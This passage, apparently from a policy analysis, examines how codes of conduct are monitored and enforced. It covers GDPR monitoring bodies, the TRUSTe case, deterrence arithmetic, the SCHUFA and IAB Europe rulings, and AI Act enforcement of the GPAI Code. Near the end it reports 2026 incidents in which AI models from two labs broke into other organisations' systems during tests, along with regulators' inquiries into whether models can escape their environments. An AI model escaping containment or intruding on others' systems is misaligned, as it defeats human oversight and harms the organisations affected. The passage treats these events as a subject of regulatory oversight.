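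Malta's Information and Data Protection Commissioner suggests a longer list of milder measures before suspension in its *Accreditation Requirements for Monitoring Bodies* (2023): training, a warning, a report to the member's board, and a formal notice that sets a deadline for specific changes. A report to the board takes almost no effort and reaches people who can overrule the manager responsible. Malta also requires monitors to publish decisions on serious breaches, such as those that lead to exclusion, whereas the cloud code mostly leaves publication to the panel.

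### Why an authority cannot expel a member

A member is subject to the monitor's sanctions because it agreed to them when it joined. Malta explicitly requires members to accept the monitor's powers "without reservations". The authority is not a party to that agreement. Its powers come from the GDPR and concern breaches of it, and a company can break a code's stricter rule without breaking the law. This supports Medzini's reading that only the monitor can expel a member.

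Letting the authority overturn a lenient sanction would also conflict with a principle of accreditation, that a monitor makes its decisions without any other organisation's approval. Companies would treat the monitor's decisions as provisional, and the authority would be back to supervising every member itself.

The cloud code partly addresses this. SCOPE Europe must tell the authority about every sanction, including private reprimands. If an authority considers a sanction too mild, SCOPE Europe must take that view into account in future decisions, but it doesn't have to reopen the case that prompted the criticism.

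In the United Kingdom, section 83 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, *General processing and codes of conduct*, now requires a monitor to report its action to the regulator only if it suspends or excludes a member. The change took effect on 5 February 2026, according to the amended UK text of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It spares monitors some paperwork over trivial breaches, but a monitor could now reprimand the same company ten times without telling the regulator. Repeated reprimands are the clearest sign that a monitor is avoiding a harder decision. A yearly table of milder sanctions would have given the regulator this information and still saved most of the paperwork.

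### What an authority can do to a monitor

An authority can withdraw a monitor's accreditation under Article 41(5) or fine it under Article 83(4)(c). The maximum fine is 10 million euros or 2 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies only to monitors with a turnover above 500 million euros. Even a fine of 1 million euros might put a small specialist out of business. Malta therefore asks applicants to show that they have insurance or capital to cover a fine.

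The GDPR's provision on fines may not cover a monitor that never looks for breaches. It refers to the monitor's duties under Article 41(4), which apply "in cases of infringement of the code". A monitor that finds a serious breach and ignores it can clearly be fined, but one that never looked could argue that it had nothing to act on. Malta's requirements are broader and mention fines for failing to deliver the monitoring itself, but a court might read the GDPR more narrowly. The authority could still withdraw accreditation from a monitor that doesn't look, because it would no longer meet the conditions for accreditation.

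Withdrawal has the opposite problem, since it also hurts members that did nothing wrong. The code can remain valid, as Medzini points out, but its members need a new monitor, and accrediting one took years in some countries. Malta's authority acknowledges that withdrawal may damage members' reputation and business, and says that, depending on the circumstances, a monitor should first get a chance to correct its failings urgently. This is fair to members, but a monitor has less to fear if it expects a second chance and knows how disruptive its removal would be.

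An authority needs penalties between warning a monitor and withdrawing its accreditation. It could forbid the monitor from admitting new members until it has cleared its overdue reviews, or make it pay for someone else to repeat a sample of its assessments. Neither measure would leave existing members without a monitor.

The threat of withdrawal would be even weaker for AI if only one organisation were qualified to do the work. A regulator would hesitate to remove the only body able to judge tests for biological weapons. Malta requires a code to plan for the monitor becoming unable to do its job. An AI code would need a named replacement with enough practice to take over. Assigning the replacement a few reviews each year would keep it ready and provide a comparison with the main monitor's results.

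### Why no sanctions have come to light

Searches covering SCOPE Europe, withdrawn accreditations and the monitor of Italy's telemarketing code found no published suspension, exclusion, withdrawal or fine. They did not cover authorities' annual reports or monitors such as AUTOCONTROL and those of the Italian credit and Polish hospital codes, which may have published cases. Private reprimands would not show up in any search. Several explanations fit this result, and they have very different implications.

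The EU Cloud Code's small membership is a good explanation for the lack of exclusions only if serious breaches are rare. In November 2026, about 23 companies had services in the code's register. Allowing for late joiners, suppose the code has had 100 company-years of membership since 2021. If, each year, one member in a hundred committed a breach that warranted exclusion, and SCOPE Europe caught every breach, there would be a 37 per cent chance of no exclusions. If five in a hundred did, the chance would be below 1 per cent.

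A monitor that refuses unfit companies has fewer to expel later. This is plausible for the large cloud providers, which already had security certificates. But none of the monitors publishes its refusals, and a member can still become careless after it is admitted.

**Private correction.** Under the cloud code, SCOPE Europe can ask a provider to stop a breach, and the panel can add a private reprimand. Most breaches probably end this way. This works well when a contract is missing a clause, but less well when a provider has concealed something from its customers.

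A provider that expects to fail can leave the code first. The public register drops the service whether the provider fails or leaves. T-Systems disappeared from the register in 2026 and no reason was given. It may have left for purely commercial reasons.

Monitors are under pressure not to punish members, because they depend on members' fees and because excluding a member makes the code look less successful. Flat fees and long notice periods reduce this pressure but don't remove it.

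The most likely explanation for the cloud code seems to be that it has few members and their problems are corrected quietly, but outsiders can't rule out reluctance to penalise members. The Belgian authority could, because the code requires SCOPE Europe to notify it of every sanction. A researcher could request the number of notifications under freedom-of-information law, which Medzini used to study how the GDPR was written. Monitors could also settle the question by publishing how many memberships ended each year through resignation, lapse or exclusion, and how many of the members that resigned were under investigation.

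### TRUSTe: a monitor that skipped its checks

TRUSTe sold privacy seals that companies displayed on their websites. It began in 1997 as a non-profit and became a for-profit company in 2008. It certified compliance with its own privacy rules and helped companies with the Safe Harbor agreement. Like a GDPR monitor, it checked companies that paid it, but no data protection authority had accredited it. US regulators had, however, encouraged such schemes as an alternative to a general privacy law.

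Doubts about TRUSTe's strictness were public long before regulators acted. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, cites a report that TRUSTe revoked only two certificates in its first ten years. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had concluded that none of them required a member to change anything or lose its seal. It investigated Gratis Internet after complaints in 2004 and cleared it. The New York attorney general later found that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users, contrary to its own privacy policy.

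Edelman also compared certified and uncertified websites using automated tests by SiteAdvisor, a company that looked for spam, malicious downloads and similar problems. Sites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely as uncertified sites to be untrustworthy. A seal is informative only if trustworthy companies get it more often than untrustworthy ones, and a monitor that rarely withdraws its seal makes that less likely. The comparison is limited because SiteAdvisor's tests covered conduct that TRUSTe's rules did not prohibit, and because Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. A competing seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements and did better, so paid certification is not inevitably worthless.

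In reply to an early version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Those figures may well have been accurate, but they cover only admission, and the failure that regulators eventually pursued was in the checks after certification.

In its complaint *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc*, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that TRUSTe had told the public it recertified every company each year. From 2006 until January 2013, the FTC alleged, TRUSTe carried out no annual review in more than 1,000 instances. The FTC also alleged that TRUSTe kept certifying companies whose privacy policies described TRUSTe as a non-profit years after it had stopped being one.

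TRUSTe (2014) said that it had missed less than 10 per cent of the reviews due, all for clients with multi-year agreements. SecurityWeek reported its chief executive as saying that it had reviewed these clients when their agreements came up for renewal. If the 10 per cent figure is right, TRUSTe had more than 10,000 reviews to do over the seven years and completed most of them. The FTC did not allege that the unreviewed companies had broken the privacy rules, so the case shows that a monitor neglected its checks for years but not that anyone's privacy suffered as a result.

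TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing, and the FTC (2015) approved the final order in March 2015. TRUSTe had to pay 200,000 dollars, stop misrepresenting its certification process, and keep detailed records of its work on children's privacy for ten years. The payment was less than 200 dollars for each missed review. A review that took one employee a day would probably have cost more, so TRUSTe may have paid less than it saved, not counting legal costs and bad publicity. Repeating the conduct would have cost far more, because the FTC could seek up to 16,000 dollars for each violation of the order.

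The law firm blog Inside Privacy noted that the order was also "silent with respect to any ramifications" for the certified companies, which could keep seals that nobody had checked on time. An AI regulator that caught a monitor skipping reviews should at least require it to carry out the missed reviews and mark the affected certificates as unverified in the meantime.

The FTC argued that TRUSTe had deceived consumers, not that it had monitored badly. A seal provider that promised less could have checked just as rarely without deceiving anyone. GDPR accreditation improves on this because the authority approves the monitor's procedures in advance and can hold it to them. With a register of due dates like the cloud code's, an authority could catch a failure like TRUSTe's within months, with very little effort, by looking for overdue reviews a few times a year.

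### When exclusion deters

A company that cares only about money will break a commitment if it expects to gain by doing so. The threat of exclusion stops it only if

chance of detection × loss from exclusion > saving from the breach.

Suppose a company saves 1 million euros by skipping a required test, and the monitor has a 10 per cent chance of finding out. To deter the company, exclusion must cost it more than 10 million euros. If exclusion would cost only 4 million, the expected loss is 400,000 euros, so the company still gains by skipping the test.

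This assumes that detection always leads to exclusion. If the monitor excludes only half of the companies it catches, the chance of exclusion falls from 10 to 5 per cent and the loss needed to deter a breach doubles to 20 million. Excluding only half therefore weakens deterrence as much as halving the chance of detection. The table gives the loss needed for different chances of exclusion.

| Chance of exclusion | Loss needed if the breach saves €1 million | Loss needed if the breach saves €100 million |
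|---|---|---|
| 5% | More than €20 million | More than €2 billion |
| 10% | More than €10 million | More than €1 billion |
| 25% | More than €4 million | More than €400 million |
| 50% | More than €2 million | More than €200 million |

If a cloud provider had a 10 per cent chance of having to pay the 22,500 euros in outstanding fees, they would deter only a breach that saved it less than 2,250 euros. Deterring larger breaches depends on the threat of losing customers. A provider that makes a 20 per cent profit on its sales would have to lose 50 million euros in sales to lose 10 million in profit. That could happen to a small specialist whose hospital clients all insist on adherence, but it is hard to imagine for Microsoft, whose customers would find it slow and expensive to move.

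Real companies are less calculating than the formula assumes. Many follow rules because their staff think they should, or because a breach could end a manager's career. The formula is most useful for the companies a monitor has most reason to worry about.

A frontier AI developer that skips a test mainly saves time, which could be worth a great deal. If a new model would earn 50 million euros a week, releasing it two weeks early brings in 100 million. With a 10 per cent chance of exclusion, the developer would have to lose more than 1 billion euros from being excluded for the threat to deter it. Raising the chance to 50 per cent, for example by giving the monitor complete test records and logs, would lower that threshold to 200 million. Better detection is probably easier to arrange than a penalty five times as large.

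### What a frontier developer would lose

The GPAI Code has no private monitor that could exclude a signatory, so what a developer would lose by exclusion can only be estimated indirectly. The best evidence comes from companies that stayed out. Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025, apparently judging that the extra scrutiny non-signatories face would be less of a burden than compliance. An excluded developer would be in much the same position, with the added embarrassment of a public finding against it. Exclusion may therefore not be much of a threat to a company that thinks as Meta did.

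A penalised member would probably lose little business, since a skipped safety test rarely affects the work customers buy a model for. Some banks and hospitals might leave if their own rules required a supplier that adheres to the code, but only if a competitor offered a similar model.

Public procurement is more promising, because a government can make adherence a condition of its contracts and so decide how much money a developer loses if it is excluded. A developer that earned 300 million euros in profit from such contracts would have a good reason to avoid exclusion. But a government may come to depend on a particular model and grant an exception just when the rule matters. Writing the conditions for exceptions into the procurement rules beforehand, and publishing each exception granted, would help.

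Insurers could charge a developer excluded from the code more or refuse to cover it. This would work for ordinary losses, such as a customer's claim over a security failure. It would work less well for catastrophic risks, because no insurer could cover the full damage and a developer without cover might keep operating anyway. Exclusion would have more effect if the law required developers to have insurance.

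Legal benefits could matter most. The protection against civil claims in California's failed Senate Bill 813 would have been valuable to a developer facing a large lawsuit, so the threat of losing it would have been serious. But a smaller benefit would be easier to take away. If exclusion could cost a company billions, the monitor would be under enormous pressure not to exclude it, and every exclusion would probably end in court.

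Exclusion has a further drawback in AI, because an expelled developer could stop giving the monitor access to its models. Outsiders would then know least about the company that had behaved worst. Suspension should therefore remove the benefits of membership but not the duties, and contract terms that preserve the monitor's access after a member resigns should also apply after a member is excluded.

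### Penalties short of exclusion

Publishing a finding is the easiest alternative, and it lets the monitor keep its member. A finding that "the developer released the model before completing two of its nine required tests" gives regulators, investors and the developer's own staff something specific to act on. It can also be proportionate, because readers can see how serious the breach was. But its effect depends on the audience, and a company that has already ignored several bad reports may ignore another. The monitor must be free to publish without the developer's consent. Redactions for security are reasonable, but they should never conceal that a breach occurred.

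Graded penalties make punishment more likely because the monitor doesn't have to choose between a private reprimand and expulsion. After a late report, it could require an extra review at the developer's expense. After a skipped test, it could withdraw the certificate for that model only, as SCOPE Europe can do for one cloud service. A repeated or deliberate breach could lead to suspension. The monitor should publish the scale in advance, with a rule that a developer that repeats a breach within two years receives the next penalty on the scale, so that the monitor can't keep issuing warnings indefinitely.

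The most fitting penalty for a rushed release may be a delay. If a developer gained two weeks by skipping a test and had a 50 per cent chance of getting caught, holding back its next release by more than four weeks would remove the expected gain. The monitor wouldn't have to estimate the company's profits, since a week of delay would offset roughly the value of a week gained. With a 10 per cent chance of detection, the delay would have to exceed 20 weeks, which probably no developer would accept in a voluntary contract. Delays are also useless against breaches that save money rather than time, such as neglecting to protect model weights.

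Developers could agree by contract to pay damages for breaches. Each developer could place a deposit with an independent trustee when it joined the code and lose part of it after a proven breach. The trustee would then already hold the money if the developer resigned. Forfeited money should not go to the monitor, because the monitor would then profit from finding breaches. It could instead fund safety research or compensate people harmed by AI systems. Courts in many countries can reduce disproportionate contractual penalties, so the contract would need to include an explanation of how the amounts were set.

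Companies would be hard to persuade to put up a large deposit. Even with good detection, deterring a breach worth 100 million euros to a company would take a deposit of at least 200 million, and no developer has an obvious reason to volunteer that much. A smaller deposit of perhaps 10 million would still be useful against late reports, missing records and refused access. These breaches save a company relatively little, but they determine whether the monitor can detect the more profitable ones.

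## What regulators and courts do when a company has signed a code

If a company breaks the law, a regulator can fine it and a court can order it to pay damages, whether or not it has signed a code. If the same conduct breaks a code it has signed, the code's monitoring body can also impose sanctions. Signing can affect how severely a regulator or court treats the company. But in the most important European case so far, a credit agency kept data no longer than an approved code allowed and still broke the law.

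### What adherence is worth under the GDPR

The GDPR lets a company use adherence to an approved code as "an element" in showing that it complies. Suppose a data protection authority asks a hospital how it checked that its cloud provider was reliable. The hospital can point to the provider's entry in the EU Cloud Code's register. The authority should count this as evidence, but it can still find the provider's security inadequate.

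Adherence also matters when an authority sets a fine. Article 83(2) lists what the authority has to consider, including how serious the violation was, how long it lasted, whether the company acted deliberately and what it did to limit the harm. Point (j) adds adherence to an approved code. The GDPR sets no discount for adherence and doesn't say it must count in the company's favour. A cloud provider that signed a detailed rule on reporting data breaches and then ignored it could hardly claim that it didn't know what to do.

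A possible discount on fines is a weak reason on its own to join a code, because a fine is unlikely in any one year. The maximum fine is 20 million euros or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches such as using data without a legal ground. It is half that for others, such as reporting a data breach late. If a large cloud provider had a 1 per cent yearly chance of a 20 million euro fine, and adherence would reduce the fine by a tenth, the expected saving would be 20,000 euros a year. SCOPE Europe charges such a provider at least 18,000 euros a year for membership and renewal.

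### SCHUFA's three-year rule

When people in Germany obtain a release from their remaining debts through insolvency, the public insolvency register shows this for six months. SCHUFA, a major German credit agency, copied this information and kept it for three years, so it could count against a loan applicant long after the register had deleted it. The three-year period came from a code of conduct that the association of German credit agencies had written and a data protection authority had approved.

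Two people wanted SCHUFA to delete the information. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse refused to order this, so they went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which put questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. The CJEU answered on 7 December 2023 in *Joined Cases C-26/22 and C-64/22* (2023).

SCHUFA relied on "legitimate interests" as its legal ground. This ground applies only if someone has a legitimate interest in the processing, the processing is strictly necessary for that interest, and the rights and interests of the person concerned do not outweigh it. The Court accepted that lenders have a legitimate interest in knowing whether a customer is likely to repay. But a release from debts is meant to let someone return to economic life, and German lawmakers had decided that after six months the debtor's interests come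 first. So a credit agency could not keep its own copy beyond that point. For the first six months, the Court left the German court to decide whether a second copy was necessary.

The approved code did not help SCHUFA. The Court held that a code's conditions for lawful processing "cannot differ" from those in the GDPR. If a code would lead to a different result, nobody may take it into account when weighing the interests. Governments had wanted much the same three decades earlier. Medzini found that the Council, while negotiating the 1995 directive, adopted a Dutch position that codes should supplement or interpret data protection law, not create exceptions to it.

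A private monitor checking whether SCHUFA deleted these entries after three years would have reported full compliance and missed this breach, because the fault was in the rule itself. A monitor that doubts whether a rule is lawful should therefore be able to refer the rule to the authority. But the authority may be reluctant to criticise a rule that it or another authority has approved. The CJEU provided some protection against this by ruling that courts can fully review an authority's decision on a complaint.

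### How German courts have treated the revised code

In a later case, a customer had paid three ordinary bills up to 21 months late. The creditors had reported the debts to SCHUFA, which kept the entries after he had paid. In April 2025, the higher regional court in Cologne awarded him 500 euros in damages. It reasoned that the public register of debtors deletes an entry after payment, so SCHUFA had to do the same. SCHUFA objected that the judgment contradicted rules the authorities had approved. 2B Advice's *Schufa ruling* (2025) concluded that a regulator's approval of a code does not reliably protect against claims for damages.

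Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned the award on 18 December 2025. According to heise online's *Credit data storage*, SCHUFA had received the entries from creditors rather than a public register, so the register's deadline did not apply. The court also accepted that an industry can set standard storage periods, provided that individual circumstances can still be taken into account.

The court then looked at the credit agencies' revised code, which the Hessian authority had approved with effect from January 2025. The code lets an agency keep an entry for three years after the debt is settled. The period falls to 18 months if the debtor paid within 100 days of the report, has no further negative entries and does not appear in the public registers. The court considered this a generally fair balance but added that debtors must be able to show special circumstances that justify an even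 shorter period. It sent the case back to Cologne to check whether the customer had such circumstances.

A debtor with unusual circumstances can still win, so the law firm Freshfields goes too far in *Federal Court of Justice strengthens credit risk management* (2026) when it calls the judgment a "clear safe harbour" for businesses. Freshfields also points to a side remark in the judgment suggesting that adherence to an approved code can carry considerable weight when a court decides whether a company owes damages. Such remarks do not bind other courts, but lawyers for companies will quote this one.

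The exception for special circumstances is hard to use. OLG Nürnberg's *Löschung von Einträgen bei einer Wirtschaftsauskunftei* (2025) concerned a mobile phone debt that a creditor had reported in 2018 and the customer had paid in January 2024. The higher regional court in Nuremberg issued the order five days after the federal ruling. The customer argued that the entry stigmatised him and that he was now married with two children. The judges replied that most debtors could say something similar, and that only quite exceptional circumstances would justify departing from the standard periods. They also noted that he had taken out six loans despite the entry, and said they intended to dismiss his appeal.

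The German and European rulings show fairly clearly that a code helps a company when the law requires a balance between interests and the code strikes a reasonable one, but does not help when the law already gives a different answer. Many duties of AI developers require such a balance, because the AI Act rarely says exactly how much testing is enough. A sensible code could therefore influence courts quite strongly in AI cases, though only a judgment on an actual developer would confirm this.

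### IAB Europe's fine for a standard it wrote

In February 2022, the Belgian data protection authority fined IAB Europe 250,000 euros over its Transparency & Consent Framework, a standard that no authority had approved as a GDPR code. The framework stores a website visitor's choices about tracking in a short piece of text called a TC String, which advertising companies pass to one another. The authority imposed the fine even though the association did not itself collect or store these strings.

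IAB Europe appealed, and the Belgian court asked the CJEU for guidance. The CJEU ruled in March 2024 that a TC String is personal data when someone can link it to an identifier such as an IP address. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the court also found that IAB Europe was a joint controller, meaning it shared legal responsibility for the strings. This was because it played a decisive part in setting why and how the data was processed. Lewis Silkin (2025), another law firm, attributes this role to the binding technical rules that IAB Europe wrote for its members. But the association was not automatically responsible for what advertisers later did with the data.

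The latest ruling came from the Market Court in Brussels on 14 May 2025. IAB Europe (2025) welcomed the judgment and stressed that the court had annulled the 2022 decision. The Belgian Data Protection Authority's *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case* (2025) emphasised that the annulment was for procedural reasons, and that the court had endorsed the authority's reasoning and confirmed the fine. Both accounts are accurate. Freshfields' *Brussels Market Court clarifies GDPR roles in AdTech* (2025) explains that the court replaced the authority's decision with its own and imposed the same fine of 250,000 euros. However, the court rejected the finding that IAB Europe was also responsible for processing within OpenRTB, the protocol companies use to auction advertising space.

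IAB Europe might still have been held to be a controller if its framework had been approved as a GDPR code, because a body that helps decide how and why others process data is a controller whatever the status of its rules. But the approval process would have required the authority to examine the framework before hundreds of companies depended on it.

The ruling should not worry most code owners. A code can require companies to obtain valid consent and keep proof of it, while leaving each company to decide how. IAB Europe went further and designed the consent signal its members had to use. The EU Cloud Code mostly lets companies choose how to meet its requirements.

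AI standard-setters seem to face less of this risk. The AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the companies that provide them, and has no obvious equivalent of a joint controller. If an industry body wrote a poor test for dangerous capabilities and every developer used it, the developers would face the fines. Developers therefore have a reason to question a weak standard, but the body that wrote it risks little except its reputation.

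### What signing the GPAI Code changes

Signing the GPAI Code has much the same legal effect as joining a GDPR code. A signatory can use the Code to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, but the Commission assesses each case on its facts and may still find a breach. A "presumption of conformity" would require the Commission to assume that a signatory complied unless it could show otherwise. The Act reserves that stronger effect for harmonised standards, although *The AI Act's GPAI Code* says signatories have it. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models when it published the Code.

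A company that declines to sign the code, as Meta did, may rely on its own safety framework, but it has to explain why that framework is good enough. A signatory can start from a text the Commission has already accepted. The Commission must also take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine, though, as under the GDPR, there is no fixed reduction.

Some of the Code's commitments may go further than the Act requires, and it is unclear what should happen when a signatory breaks one. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* warns that companies will stop promising anything extra if they face the same enforcement for voluntary measures as for legal duties. It suggests that the Commission announce a clear separation between the two, or protect companies that make a good-faith effort. The concern is reasonable, but companies can easily make promises that nobody enforces. A private monitor could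 check the extra commitments and publish the results, while the Commission reserved fines for breaches of the law.

The Commission can also give the Code "general validity" throughout the EU. The Act does not specify what this would mean for a company that has not signed. On one reading, the Code would become the only acceptable way to comply, and Meta would have to follow it despite having refused to sign. On a narrower reading, general validity would only confirm that the Code is valid throughout the EU, which seems odd for a code that already applies at EU level. But the broader reading would turn a voluntary code into something very close to legislation.

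### Powers and penalties

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them by demanding information, evaluating models itself, ordering changes and imposing fines. It can fine a company for refusing information or access as well as for breaking its main duties, so a company can't avoid a penalty by withholding evidence.

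Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can ask for access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure it runs on, including more access than the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. This is useful because a developer that could see the Commission's tests could prepare its next model for them.

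The Commission may keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and early evidence of a breach. Ordinarily, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

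American penalties are much smaller.

| Law | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Role of the company's commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Data protection authorities | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; half that for some breaches | Adherence to an approved code is a factor in setting the fine |
| AI Act (general-purpose models) | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Commitments in the GPAI Code are a factor in setting the fine |
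| California, Senate Bill 53 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | Breaking its own safety framework is a violation |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Breaking its own safety framework is a violation |

For a developer with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the maximum fine under the AI Act is 600 million. In the previous section's example, the developer earned 100 million by skipping a test and releasing a model two weeks early. A fine of 600 million would deter this if the chance of paying it were higher than about 17 per cent. A fine of 1 million dollars would not, even if the attorney general caught every case. If a court counted nine skipped tests as nine violations, the total in California would still be only 9 million dollars. The state laws may work through publicity, or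 because managers don't want to break the law, but their fines are too small to add much deterrence.

Both state laws also reserve these penalties for large developers, and neither lets officials take a model off the market, as the Commission can. But some violations of these laws are easy to prove. If a developer promises in its framework to run a certain test before release, the attorney general only has to show that the developer didn't run it, not that the test was necessary. A developer that publishes the same framework in Europe and California could therefore face proceedings in both places over one broken promise.

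### The Commission's planned investigations

The first serious test of the AI Act's powers concerns the 2026 incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating both companies. They had already handed over documents voluntarily. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

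Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open later that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission wanted to know more about the break-ins and whether they had affected any EU-based organisations. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was still assessing the replies. Even if proceedings open, they may end without a fine.

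The main legal obstacle is the AI Act's exemption for research and testing, which some lawyers say covers these incidents. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The text of the Act gives the Commission a decent argument that Article 55 covers what happens before a model's release. The article requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale or use. The word "development" would have little purpose if the article covered only what happens after release. The companies can reply that Article 55 applies only to models on the EU market, which would leave out Anthropic's internal research model.

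The companies could also object that all the incidents they have disclosed from their own tests took place before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine. The duty to assess risks already existed, but a court might hesitate to approve a fine for conduct that nobody could have fined at the time. The Commission could avoid both objections by focusing on what the companies do now, such as whether their current risk assessments cover a model escaping from a test. It would also clearly have the power to act on misleading answers to its October requests.

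Both companies signed the GPAI Code, so the Commission will probably judge them by its commitments. But if the lawyers are right about the exemption, a signatory could break a promise about internal testing without breaking the law. The Commission would then have no breach to punish, and so no fine to reduce, and only people the company had agreed to give access could check whether it kept the promise.

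### Direct supervision or a private monitor

The number of companies partly determines whether a public regulator should check them directly, as under the AI Act, or leave most of the work to a private monitor, as under a GDPR code.

Data protection authorities supervise almost every organisation in their country, and only five in the EU considered their staffing adequate, so they need help with routine checks. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that the AI Office had more than 140 staff in mid-2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. If the GPAI Code's safety chapter applies to 5 to 15 providers, as its drafters expected, the unit has roughly three to eight people for each provider, a far higher ratio than any data protection authority has.

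Whether this is enough depends on how thorough the checks are. The review schedule suggested earlier would take 180 days of expert time a year for one developer, or 2,700 days for 15 developers, which is about 14 people working full time. The safety unit could in theory manage this, but its staff also have to read incident reports, answer companies' questions and prepare legal cases. A single investigation of a large developer could occupy many of them for months.

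Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, so they are better suited to investigating break-ins than to reviewing tests for biological weapons risks. For other subjects, the Commission can consult a panel of 60 independent experts. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced their appointment in June. The panel held a special meeting on models escaping control on 9 October. Most of its members work in academia, so they can advise on a test more easily than spend weeks running one. A private organisation like METR has people who run tests every day, and it can probably hire more of them faster than the Commission can.

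Private monitors are also quicker. OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July 2026, and more than four months later the Commission was still deciding whether to open proceedings. In the meantime, METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report. Litigation adds further delay. More than three years passed between the Belgian authority's decision on IAB Europe and the Market Court's ruling. Some of this delay comes from the power to punish. A company facing a fine of hundreds of millions has a right to see the evidence and answer it, whereas METR doesn't fine anyone and can publish an opinion in weeks. In an emergency, the Commission can block a model, which is a stronger power than any private monitor has.

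The public regulator has a clear advantage in access. METR sees only what Anthropic agrees to show it, and another developer could refuse. The Commission can demand a model's weights from every provider that the Act covers. This creates another place from which someone could steal the weights, so the experts the Commission appoints must have proper security.

The public may not learn much more from direct supervision. The Commission has to protect business secrets, just as METR has to accept Anthropic's redactions. The rules could also discourage outsiders from helping. Anyone who volunteers a document for proceedings agrees that the accused company may see it, normally with secrets removed. The company's outside lawyers and experts may see the full text. An evaluator that depends on a developer for work might hesitate to send the Commission its notes.

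Capture is a danger in both designs. A private monitor may go easy on a company that pays its fees. The AI Office doesn't need developers' money, but it belongs to the Commission, whose political leaders also negotiate trade deals and want Europe's AI industry to grow. The GDPR requires data protection authorities to act with "complete independence" and take instructions from nobody, but the AI Office has no such protection. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it had dropped a case because the evidence was weak or because a foreign government had complained. Publishing the reasons for closing each investigation would help, even with confidential details removed.

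Direct supervision by the regulator looks better than private monitoring for duties that the law already imposes on a handful of developers. The regulator has enough staff to do much of the work, and only it can force a reluctant company to give access to its systems. The case for a private monitor is stronger for promises the law does not cover, such as those about internal models, and in countries without a regulator like the AI Office.

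The AI Act also allows a mixture of the two. The Commission can choose independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, though the developer may object to its choice. An organisation like METR could then work with the backing of the Commission's legal powers, without needing the developer's goodwill. The rules on independence are too loose. The Commission has to consider an expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, but it doesn't have to reject an expert who has them. A strict bar like the three-year one for SCOPE Europe's staff might exclude most of the people who know how to test these models, so the Commission will probably have to accept some experts with recent ties to the industry. It should at least publish those ties.
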